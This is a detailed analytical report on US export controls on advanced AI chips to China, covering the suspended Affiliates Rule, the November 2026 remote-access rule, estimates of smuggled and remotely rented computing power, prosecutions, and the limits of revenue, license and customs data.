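A company on the Entity List can avoid the license requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to prevent this. As BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains, the rule automatically applied the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

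The rule added together the shares of listed owners, so it covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. It also applied down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of firm A, and A owned half of firm B, the rule covered B too, although the listed company's indirect share of B was only a quarter.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, this one changed the regulations in practice, but only briefly. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publication. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026, and the same legal text scheduled the rule to return the next day without further action by officials.

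BIS estimated that the suspension would result in 245 fewer license applications over the year, more than twice the number it expected the H200 rule to add. The figure may understate the trade affected because it excludes sales that companies gave up without applying.

On 5 November 2026, five days before the rule was due to take effect again, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice does not explain the decision. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the trade truce between the US and China.

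China's actions support that interpretation. On 9 November, its Ministry of Commerce extended its own suspension of export controls imposed on 16 American entities in April 2025. The extension began on 10 November and also lasts two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes no mention of the Affiliates Rule, but reports that a ministry spokesperson linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks. The two countries' extensions have the same length and start date, which is hard to explain except as an exchange.

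The Affiliates Rule is therefore still suspended as of early December 2026. It will legally return in January unless BIS acts. The same was true in early November, and BIS acted to keep it suspended. A forecaster should give the legal default some weight, but should give more to the state of the trade talks. BIS also added no Chinese companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and July 2026, as Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing.

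The suspension probably makes less difference for the most advanced chips than for other goods, because the 2023 requirement already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. An affiliate of a listed company can more easily benefit when it buys less advanced chips or other technology that would need a license only because of the list.

### Southeast Asia and remote access

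In July 2025, two months after BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, the press described a draft rule that would restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Officials worried that companies there were passing chips on to China. Licensing also could not yet stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries instead of importing them.

Renting was legal because of how BIS had defined an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It confirmed this view in 2014. A data center in Singapore could therefore serve a customer in Beijing with chips that could not be shipped to Beijing without a license.

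BIS introduced controls on both problems in the rule that was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", so a search of the regulations for only "AI" may miss it.

**Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. This applies anywhere in the world, and it covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Total processing performance above 12 million counts as significant. At about 15,800 for each H200, the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

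12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is a low threshold. BIS approved about a hundred times as many H200s for Alibaba alone. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because the rule adds up the chips in data centers that share work over a network. Even if the chips were exported for another purpose, a data center's owner or operator must get a license once the data center begins to supply Chinese customers above the limit.

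BIS will review applications case by case instead of imposing a ban, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS argues that these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese internet companies, which run such systems at large scale. It may also be hard to police, since the chips that rank videos can also train language models.

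Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". These restrictions would apply to future purchases, and the chips they already have may stay in place. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier such arrangements were legal, so some operators may also face questions about past arrangements.

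Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten their treatment under US export rules. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

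These invented cases illustrate how the two requirements overlap. A Malaysian company that buys 500 H200s for a data center in Kuala Lumpur needs a license because of the country. An American cloud company that puts 5,000 there and rents 2,000 to a Chinese AI developer is exempt from the country requirement because it is American, but it needs a license because of the customer. A data center in Norway that rents 500 H200s to the same developer needs no license under either requirement, unless linked sites bring the total above the limit.

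The rule also affects chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced chip for an outside designer must presume that the chip is in the restricted class unless it can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a place where AI chips require an export license. The change is meant to keep companies from using factories in third countries to make chips they could not import.

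News reports sometimes missed these details. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricted exports to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. The legal text is much broader, covering data centers anywhere that serve companies from those countries. A reader relying on the article would have expected no effect on chips that a Chinese company rents in Japan, for example.

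### What came before the release

The Commerce Department was under growing pressure in the weeks before it published the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing the text and that publishing it could help answer critics. On 14 November, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reported that the department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Huang had resigned from Nvidia a few days earlier.

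BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated 15 November. The release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An agency has little reason to say publicly that others wrote its rule, so the phrase may reflect a dispute within the administration over who had caused the delay.

The timing does not show that any one of these events caused the release. The rule is 132 pages long, and the press had described a draft more than a year earlier, so officials must have done much of the work before November. Pressure in November could explain why they finally published it. A week and a half before the release, the same agency had postponed the Affiliates Rule as the trade truce continued, so there was no general turn toward stricter controls.

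BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the rule in response. No delivery data yet show whether the rule has reduced the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Dates and lags

The length of a delay depends on the starting date. The remote-access rule took effect four days after the press release, four months after Kessler told Congress to expect more regulation, about 16 months after the press described the draft, and 18 months after BIS promised, in May 2025, to replace the Diffusion Rule. The four-day figure is almost useless for forecasting because BIS had finished the legal text before it made the announcement. The 16-month figure is more useful for judging how soon a reported plan will become law.

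| Measure | Announcement | Legal text | Effective date | Status in early December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Published 15 January 2025 | 13 January 2025; compliance due 15 May 2025 | Never enforced; mostly rescinded | 4 months from announcement to compliance date |
| Rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule | 13 May 2025 | Published 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | In force | 18 months |
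| License requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad | Confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 | In the regulations since 17 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 | In force | 12½ months from the non-enforcement announcement to the guidance |
| Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | Published 30 September 2025; suspensions published 12 November 2025 and 9 November 2026 | In force for about six weeks, until 10 November 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | At least 15 months from publication to lasting effect |
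| Controls on remote access and five more countries | Draft reported July 2025; press release 15 November 2026 | Published 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026; existing services have until 17 February 2027 | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 | About 16 months from the reported draft |

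## How much restricted computing power reached China in spite of the rules?

Chinese companies have obtained advanced American computing power outside the licensing system in three ways. Smugglers have diverted controlled chips into China. Chinese firms have also rented controlled chips in data centers abroad, which was mostly lawful until BIS's rule of November 2026. And they have bought chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fall below the control thresholds, so the sellers needed no license.

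Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power covers the other two routes.

| Route | Legal status | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China, through 2025 | Unlawful | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | Mostly lawful until 19 November 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
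| Chips designed to fall below the thresholds | Lawful when sold | 400,000 | No separate range | ChinaTalk |

The last figure is the sum of ChinaTalk's estimates for Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X, which were sold to China between late 2022 and April 2025. The three routes total about 2.1 million H100e, more than twice the 904,000 that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers. Only the smuggled chips were both subject to export controls and located in China.

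### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100e, is about 3 percent of the world's total and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power. These shares leave out chips that Chinese firms use abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for those chips lowers the smuggled share at the median to a little over a fifth.

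A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total at both points and combined the results.

For the supply end, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it. One concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer (about 141,000 H100e), and the other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (about 111,000). Epoch AI then adjusted the list in three ways:

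- **Arrival.** Some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers did, and between none and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips.
- **Accuracy.** Courts have not tested most of the allegations, so Epoch AI assumed that about 80 percent of the reported volume was real, with a range from 61 to 94 percent.
- **Detection.** Much smuggling never becomes public. Epoch AI assumed that the known cases were about 25 percent of the total, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60.

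No one has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for other offenses, which are about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

A rough calculation with middle values shows how the adjustments work. Taking the midpoint of the two arrival ranges cuts the list from 282,000 to about 190,000 H100e, and 80 percent accuracy leaves about 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate adds back the undetected cases:

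153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from all the ranges, gives a median of 530,000 for this end. The detection rate affects the result most. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 percent gives about 1.5 million and 80 percent gives about 190,000. Varying accuracy across its whole range changes the result only from about 470,000 to 720,000.

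To estimate the total from the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150. It assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked the H20. It then increased the result to account for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

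Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the supply end, and got a range narrower than either. The narrower range is justified only if the errors at the two ends are independent. But several cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 came from the Super Micro scheme, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

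### Other counts of smuggled chips

Later estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

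Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model for the buyers' side of its estimate. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure and added 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI estimates 23 percent more chips and 47 percent more computing power than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined. The difference in computing power is larger mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer, faster models.

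A single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, reported far smaller quantities. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The two total about $15 million, or 0.6 percent of the value alleged in the Super Micro case.

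The C4ADS figures are consistent with Epoch AI's. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly and wrote that its findings almost certainly understate the volume, so its total is a very low minimum. The records are better evidence of who the buyers are, and most of the institutions they name have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that controlled Nvidia chips kept appearing after successive rounds of restrictions.

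### The prosecutions

The Super Micro case is about eight times as large by value as the next largest case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors in New York accused Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, and two others of secretly diverting servers worth billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors put sales to an intermediary company at $2.5 billion and specified that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro or Nvidia.

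| Case | Alleged scale | Alleged exports | Charges | Delay from shipment to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, two California residents | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 1 to 34 months |
| Tampa, the buyer Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips believed to have reached China | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | Up to 26 months |
| New York, Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | Up to about 2 years; 10 to 11 months for the $510 million |
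| Attempted purchase from a California company | About $170 million; no chips delivered | Attempt failed by February 2024 | March 2026 | About 25 months |

Two more cases are large enough to belong on Epoch AI's list. In a Houston investigation, U.S. Department of Justice officials announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and a company and its owner pleaded guilty. *5G CATS*, a paper on verifying where chips are (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, over more than $300 million of equipment. The list closed in April, so it could not include the second case. Any exports in that case that took place before 2026 are an example of what the detection rate was meant to allow for.

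The delays are long even for exports that continued until shortly before the arrests. GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* reports that the alleged exports in the Los Angeles case began almost three years before the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Tampa defendants began exporting in September 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the Super Micro charges to 19 March 2026.

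Part of the delay comes after the authorities learn of a case. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) covers the failed purchase, and The Daily Signal, in what appears to be an account of the same complaint, reports that Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities. Charges still took two years. Cases from 2025 will therefore go on surfacing through 2027, and a forecaster's estimate made now probably omits some cases from the most recent year.

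Allegations can also overstate how many servers reached China. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and alleged that 74 of them, or 57 percent, had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. That share is near the bottom of the range Epoch AI assumed for the Super Micro servers. Inspections can be unreliable too. American prosecutors allege that 2,107 servers counted by Super Micro's compliance staff in August 2025 were nonworking dummies.

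One of the three Super Micro defendants pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to give information. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large. On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They accuse Shao of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

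The new charges give reasons both to raise and to lower Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which now looks less likely. But it also treated Megaspeed as unconnected with the Super Micro scheme. If some of the same servers are in both entries, it counted them twice.

### Chips that stay abroad

Remote use is the largest route and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it with a simulation that used a range for each known chip cluster serving Chinese firms. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and other parts of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. It asked the four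 major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader commented on the article that distance matters little for training and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are the greater obstacle. The objection is persuasive, since the chips in a training run exchange data mostly within one site. A developer in Beijing who rents a cluster in Johor probably gets most of the benefit of owning it, except that the operator can cut off access.

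Remote use and smuggling are hard to tell apart from outside, as the case of Megaspeed shows. C4ADS puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, making it the largest importer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed could generally have rented those chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia legally, but moving them to China would have been illegal. Press investigators counted at least 136,000 chips imported, while Nvidia cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference is the 50,000 in Epoch AI's list. Some of those chips may not have been installed, since US officials found chips still in their boxes at one Malaysian data center, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton.

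### Chips below the threshold

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the rules. The A800 and H800 had slower links than the A100 and H100 but nearly the same arithmetic speed, and Chinese firms bought about 237,000 of them before BIS restricted them in October 2023. The firms then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only about 224,000 H100e because the H20 has roughly 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models, so H100e understates what China gained from chips designed to fit the rules.

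The current chip of this kind is the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million.

Almost none of these cards have arrived. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia planned early samples for December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, and one source thought Nvidia could make no more than three million cards worldwide in 2027. By early November the outlook for the next few months was worse, with some tens of thousands of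 cards expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, which cites Bloomberg. Radar Digital's *Nvidia*, which covers the same Bloomberg report, adds that one large buyer projected 700,000 cards by the end of 2027, or about 12 percent of the orders.

At least one order is on public record. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards and warned investors that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or shrink the delivery. Like approvals for the H200, orders for the card are a poor measure of computing power, but here the obstacle is factory capacity, which Nvidia prefers to use for more profitable chips.

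### Do the controls still bind?

China's share of the world's computing power suggests that the controls did not fail, despite the smuggling. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April, and its median estimate of smuggling raises the share that Chinese companies own from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent. Even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range and ChinaTalk's other figures hold, China would have about 4 million H100e, or a fifth of the world total instead of 14 percent.

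Buyers' behavior also suggests that Blackwell chips are hard to get in China, since companies that could easily get them would have little reason to order six million workstation cards. In 2025 Chinese firms showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card similar to the RTX Pro 5500, because they thought it too expensive and hoped the US government would allow better chips. Kwon reports that its price in China has since doubled, although Nvidia has stopped making it. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

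Scarcity alone is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because Nvidia could not meet demand anywhere in 2026 and the Chinese government was limiting H200 imports. A price premium inside China is stronger evidence, but it also reflects both governments' restrictions. The rest of the evidence best fits Costello's conclusion from the procurement records that the controls caused friction and shortages without stopping military access.

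### What the estimates can settle

Smuggling brought more than a few thousand chips into China, since the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say arrived in two months would alone have held more than that. It did not give Chinese companies the same access to chips that American companies have. The estimates are too uncertain to determine whether smuggling brought in more computing power than lawful imports did. ChinaTalk's medians for the two are almost equal, at about 450,000 and 460,000 H100e, and its range for smuggling runs from less than half to nearly three times the median.

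A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. That supports the total but not the individual estimates behind it, because an overestimate of smuggling could offset an underestimate of remote use.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also stops at the end of 2025, before the H200 sales, the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned firms and the November rule. Smuggling rose between 2024 and 2025, partly because the H20 ban gave buyers a new reason to use the unofficial market. Epoch AI does not predict whether smuggling rose or fell after that, because several large operations have been broken up and the effect of looser rules on lawful shipments is uncertain.

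Later prosecutions will help to estimate the detection rate. If prosecutors keep bringing large new cases about exports from 2024 and 2025, the cases known now were a small part of the total, and the upper half of Epoch AI's range becomes more likely. A lack of new cases would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that little smuggling had gone undetected or that investigators had stopped looking.

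## What do delivery data show, and where do they mislead?

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain partly because each kind of delivery data records only one step in a chip's delivery. Licensed sales are hard to measure for the same reason. Nvidia's reported revenue up to 25 October 2026 implies that it had sold China at most about 150,000 H200s under license. Twelve days later, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong alone.

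| Data | Step recorded | Usual delay | Likely error as a measure of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | Sale to Nvidia's immediate customer | 3 to 16 weeks | Too high or too low for any one country |
| License records | Approval | About six months in the one large release | Too high |
| The destination's import records | Arrival | One to two months | Too low where importers mislabel goods; too high where the category includes ordinary computers |
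| The origin's export records | Dispatch | One to two months | Too low where exporters hide the goods or their destination |
| Unofficial prices | Scarcity among buyers | Days | Overstate scarcity if sellers ask more than they get |
| Anonymous reports | Any step | Days to weeks | Unpredictable |
| Court cases | Diversion | One month to nearly three years | Too low in total, though single allegations can be too high |

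### Company revenue

Nvidia's accounts are hard to falsify, because auditors check them every year and investors can sue over false statements. Nvidia also publishes them quickly. Its results for the quarter to 25 October came out on 17 November, about three to sixteen weeks after the sales they covered.

The accounts are much less reliable on where the chips went. Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. Under this rule, China and Hong Kong made up $19.7 billion of sales in the year to January 2026, about 9 percent of the total. If ByteDance buys chips directly for a data center in Malaysia, the sale counts as Chinese although the chips never enter China. Chips that a Taiwanese server maker buys and then sells to a Chinese company in finished machines count as a sale to Taiwan.

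Nvidia adopted the headquarters rule in late 2025, after previously using the customer's billing address. The change raised its China figure for the year ending January 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, although no additional chips had moved.

Forecasts are weaker evidence than results. For example, Nvidia left $2.4 billion of licensed sales out of its August 2026 forecast. A company can leave China out of a forecast to avoid disappointing investors, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean it expects no sales there.

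### License records

License records show what BIS approved. The records that the House committee released in November were already six months old, and they overstate deliveries because most of the approved chips had not shipped. Chips can also leave the country named on the license.

Such a case emerged in late November 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to the founder of Megaspeed. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte responded to the discovery of a server in Shanghai by saying it had sent that server to Malaysia. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*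 (2026) adds that Chinese financing documents list a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan. An analyst who relied on the export license would have counted the equipment in Malaysia, while the evidence that it was in Shanghai came from lenders' paperwork, which was not created to track exports.

### Customs records

Customs agencies record goods as they cross a border, so their data come closest to measuring delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Ordinary computers cannot plausibly explain that much growth, so the figures were an early sign that AI servers were reaching Malaysia in large numbers. But customs categories also include ordinary computers, and the figures do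 not show whether the servers stayed there.

Smugglers also lie on customs forms. In June 2026, Malaysian officials seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components" bound for elsewhere in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, describes servers falsely declared as electric components before re-export. If these shipments had gone through, trade statistics would have misclassified them or, for goods only in transit, might have omitted them.

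### Mirror statistics

Analysts can sometimes detect false declarations by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Economists had done this for decades, but the modern version of the method comes from Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). The paper compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China with the mainland's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The two should roughly match, but for many products the recorded imports were smaller.

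Fisman and Wei then tested whether these "missing imports" increased with the incentive to lie. Chinese importers owed tariffs and value-added tax, while exporters in Hong Kong had little reason to misreport. The gap between the two sets of records was larger for products with higher taxes, and each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3 percent more evasion. The gap was also larger when a similar product had a lower tax, which suggests that importers were relabeling goods. Honest recording errors would be unlikely to follow tax rates so closely.

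For servers from Malaysia, the gap runs the other way. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared China's recorded imports for 2024–25 with Malaysia's recorded exports:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

The reversal fits the incentives for chip smuggling. A smuggler in Malaysia would want to hide the export, because moving the chips to China breaks US law. The importer broke no Chinese rule by bringing in Nvidia servers in those years, but would have risked trouble with Chinese customs by declaring them falsely.

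Export and import records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a buyer in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. The two customs agencies may also classify the same goods differently, one as servers and the other as parts.

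Differences in price and timing can explain only a little of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which might add 10 percent. Even if every shipment had also doubled in price on the way, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would have become about $1.3 billion, leaving $2.5 billion unexplained. Over a two-year period, goods in transit at the start largely offset goods in transit at the end.

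The date of Malaysia's permit rule complicates the argument that chips were smuggled. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia began requiring permits, and 30 days' notice before shipment, on 14 July 2025. Malaysian law therefore gave exporters less reason to lie to Malaysian customs during the first 18 months of the period. They may still have lied because they feared that Malaysian officials would pass the records to the US government.

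Monthly data could help distinguish these explanations. If exporters were hiding shipments, the gap should have changed after July 2025, and it should be much larger for servers than for laptops or disk drives. If distributors were rerouting ordinary goods, Malaysia's recorded exports of servers to Singapore and Hong Kong should be large enough to account for the gap.

The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 65,000 to 90,000 AI chips, at prices from $35,000 per chip in an older Nvidia server to as much as $49,000 per chip in a Blackwell rack. That is about half the number of chips in the cases from which Epoch AI built its smuggling estimate. Megaspeed operated in Malaysia, so some servers may be in both figures, and adding the figures would count those servers twice. The gap is best read as a rough ceiling on smuggled servers that Chinese importers declared as Malaysian. It doesn't cover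 servers that smugglers mislabeled in China or sent through other countries.

### How Epoch AI turns records into chip counts

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips are and company accounts to estimate how many exist. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, published in October 2026, combines global customs data with data on domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

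This 10 percent is based on where chips are located, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies own or ChinaTalk's estimate of what they can use. For example, chips that ByteDance rents in Johor count as Malaysian by location, Oracle's by ownership, and Chinese by use.

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from Nvidia's revenue. It takes the revenue from computing products, which has been 80 to 85 percent of data center revenue in recent years, and subtracts a small share for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on remarks by Nvidia's executives, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

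Nvidia has supplied one good check on the results. Huang disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The revenue method gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Its total is only 2 percent too low because a Hopper figure 8 percent too high partly offsets a Blackwell figure 15 percent too low. The error could be considerably larger for a single model in a single country.

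### Why do Nvidia's sales not match the stock in Hong Kong?

The same method gives a rough count of the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia has not disclosed their price, but Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s sold for $22,000 to $30,000 each in 2025, with a central estimate of about $25,600. Sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October and less than $890 million in the quarter before, for a total of less than $3.3 billion.

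| Price per chip | Chips implied by $2.4 billion | Chips implied by both quarters | Revenue from 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 109,000 | Under 150,000 | $13.2 billion |
| $25,600 | 94,000 | Under 129,000 | $15.4 billion |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | Under 110,000 | $18.0 billion |

The H200 stock that AsiaOne reported would have brought in at least four times what Nvidia earned. A low price cannot explain the gap, because Nvidia would have had to sell the H200 for about $5,500, half the price of the much weaker H20.

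Nvidia probably did not sell the missing chips after its quarter ended on 25 October. It would have had to deliver some 450,000 of them, worth $10 billion or more, in the twelve days before the Reuters report. According to Reuters, the company's forecast for the new quarter included no licensed Hopper chips. Nvidia's previous forecast had been too cautious, but the company would hardly have left out $10 billion of sales it had already made.

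Nvidia's accounts, like US export rules, group Hong Kong with China, so the $2.4 billion would already include a sale to a Chinese company that kept the chips in Hong Kong.

If Nvidia still owned most of the chips, the mismatch would disappear, because a company books revenue only when it hands over control of the goods. But Nvidia would then have paid for tests in American laboratories and a 25 percent import duty on chips it had not sold, a year after losing $4.5 billion on unsold H20s.

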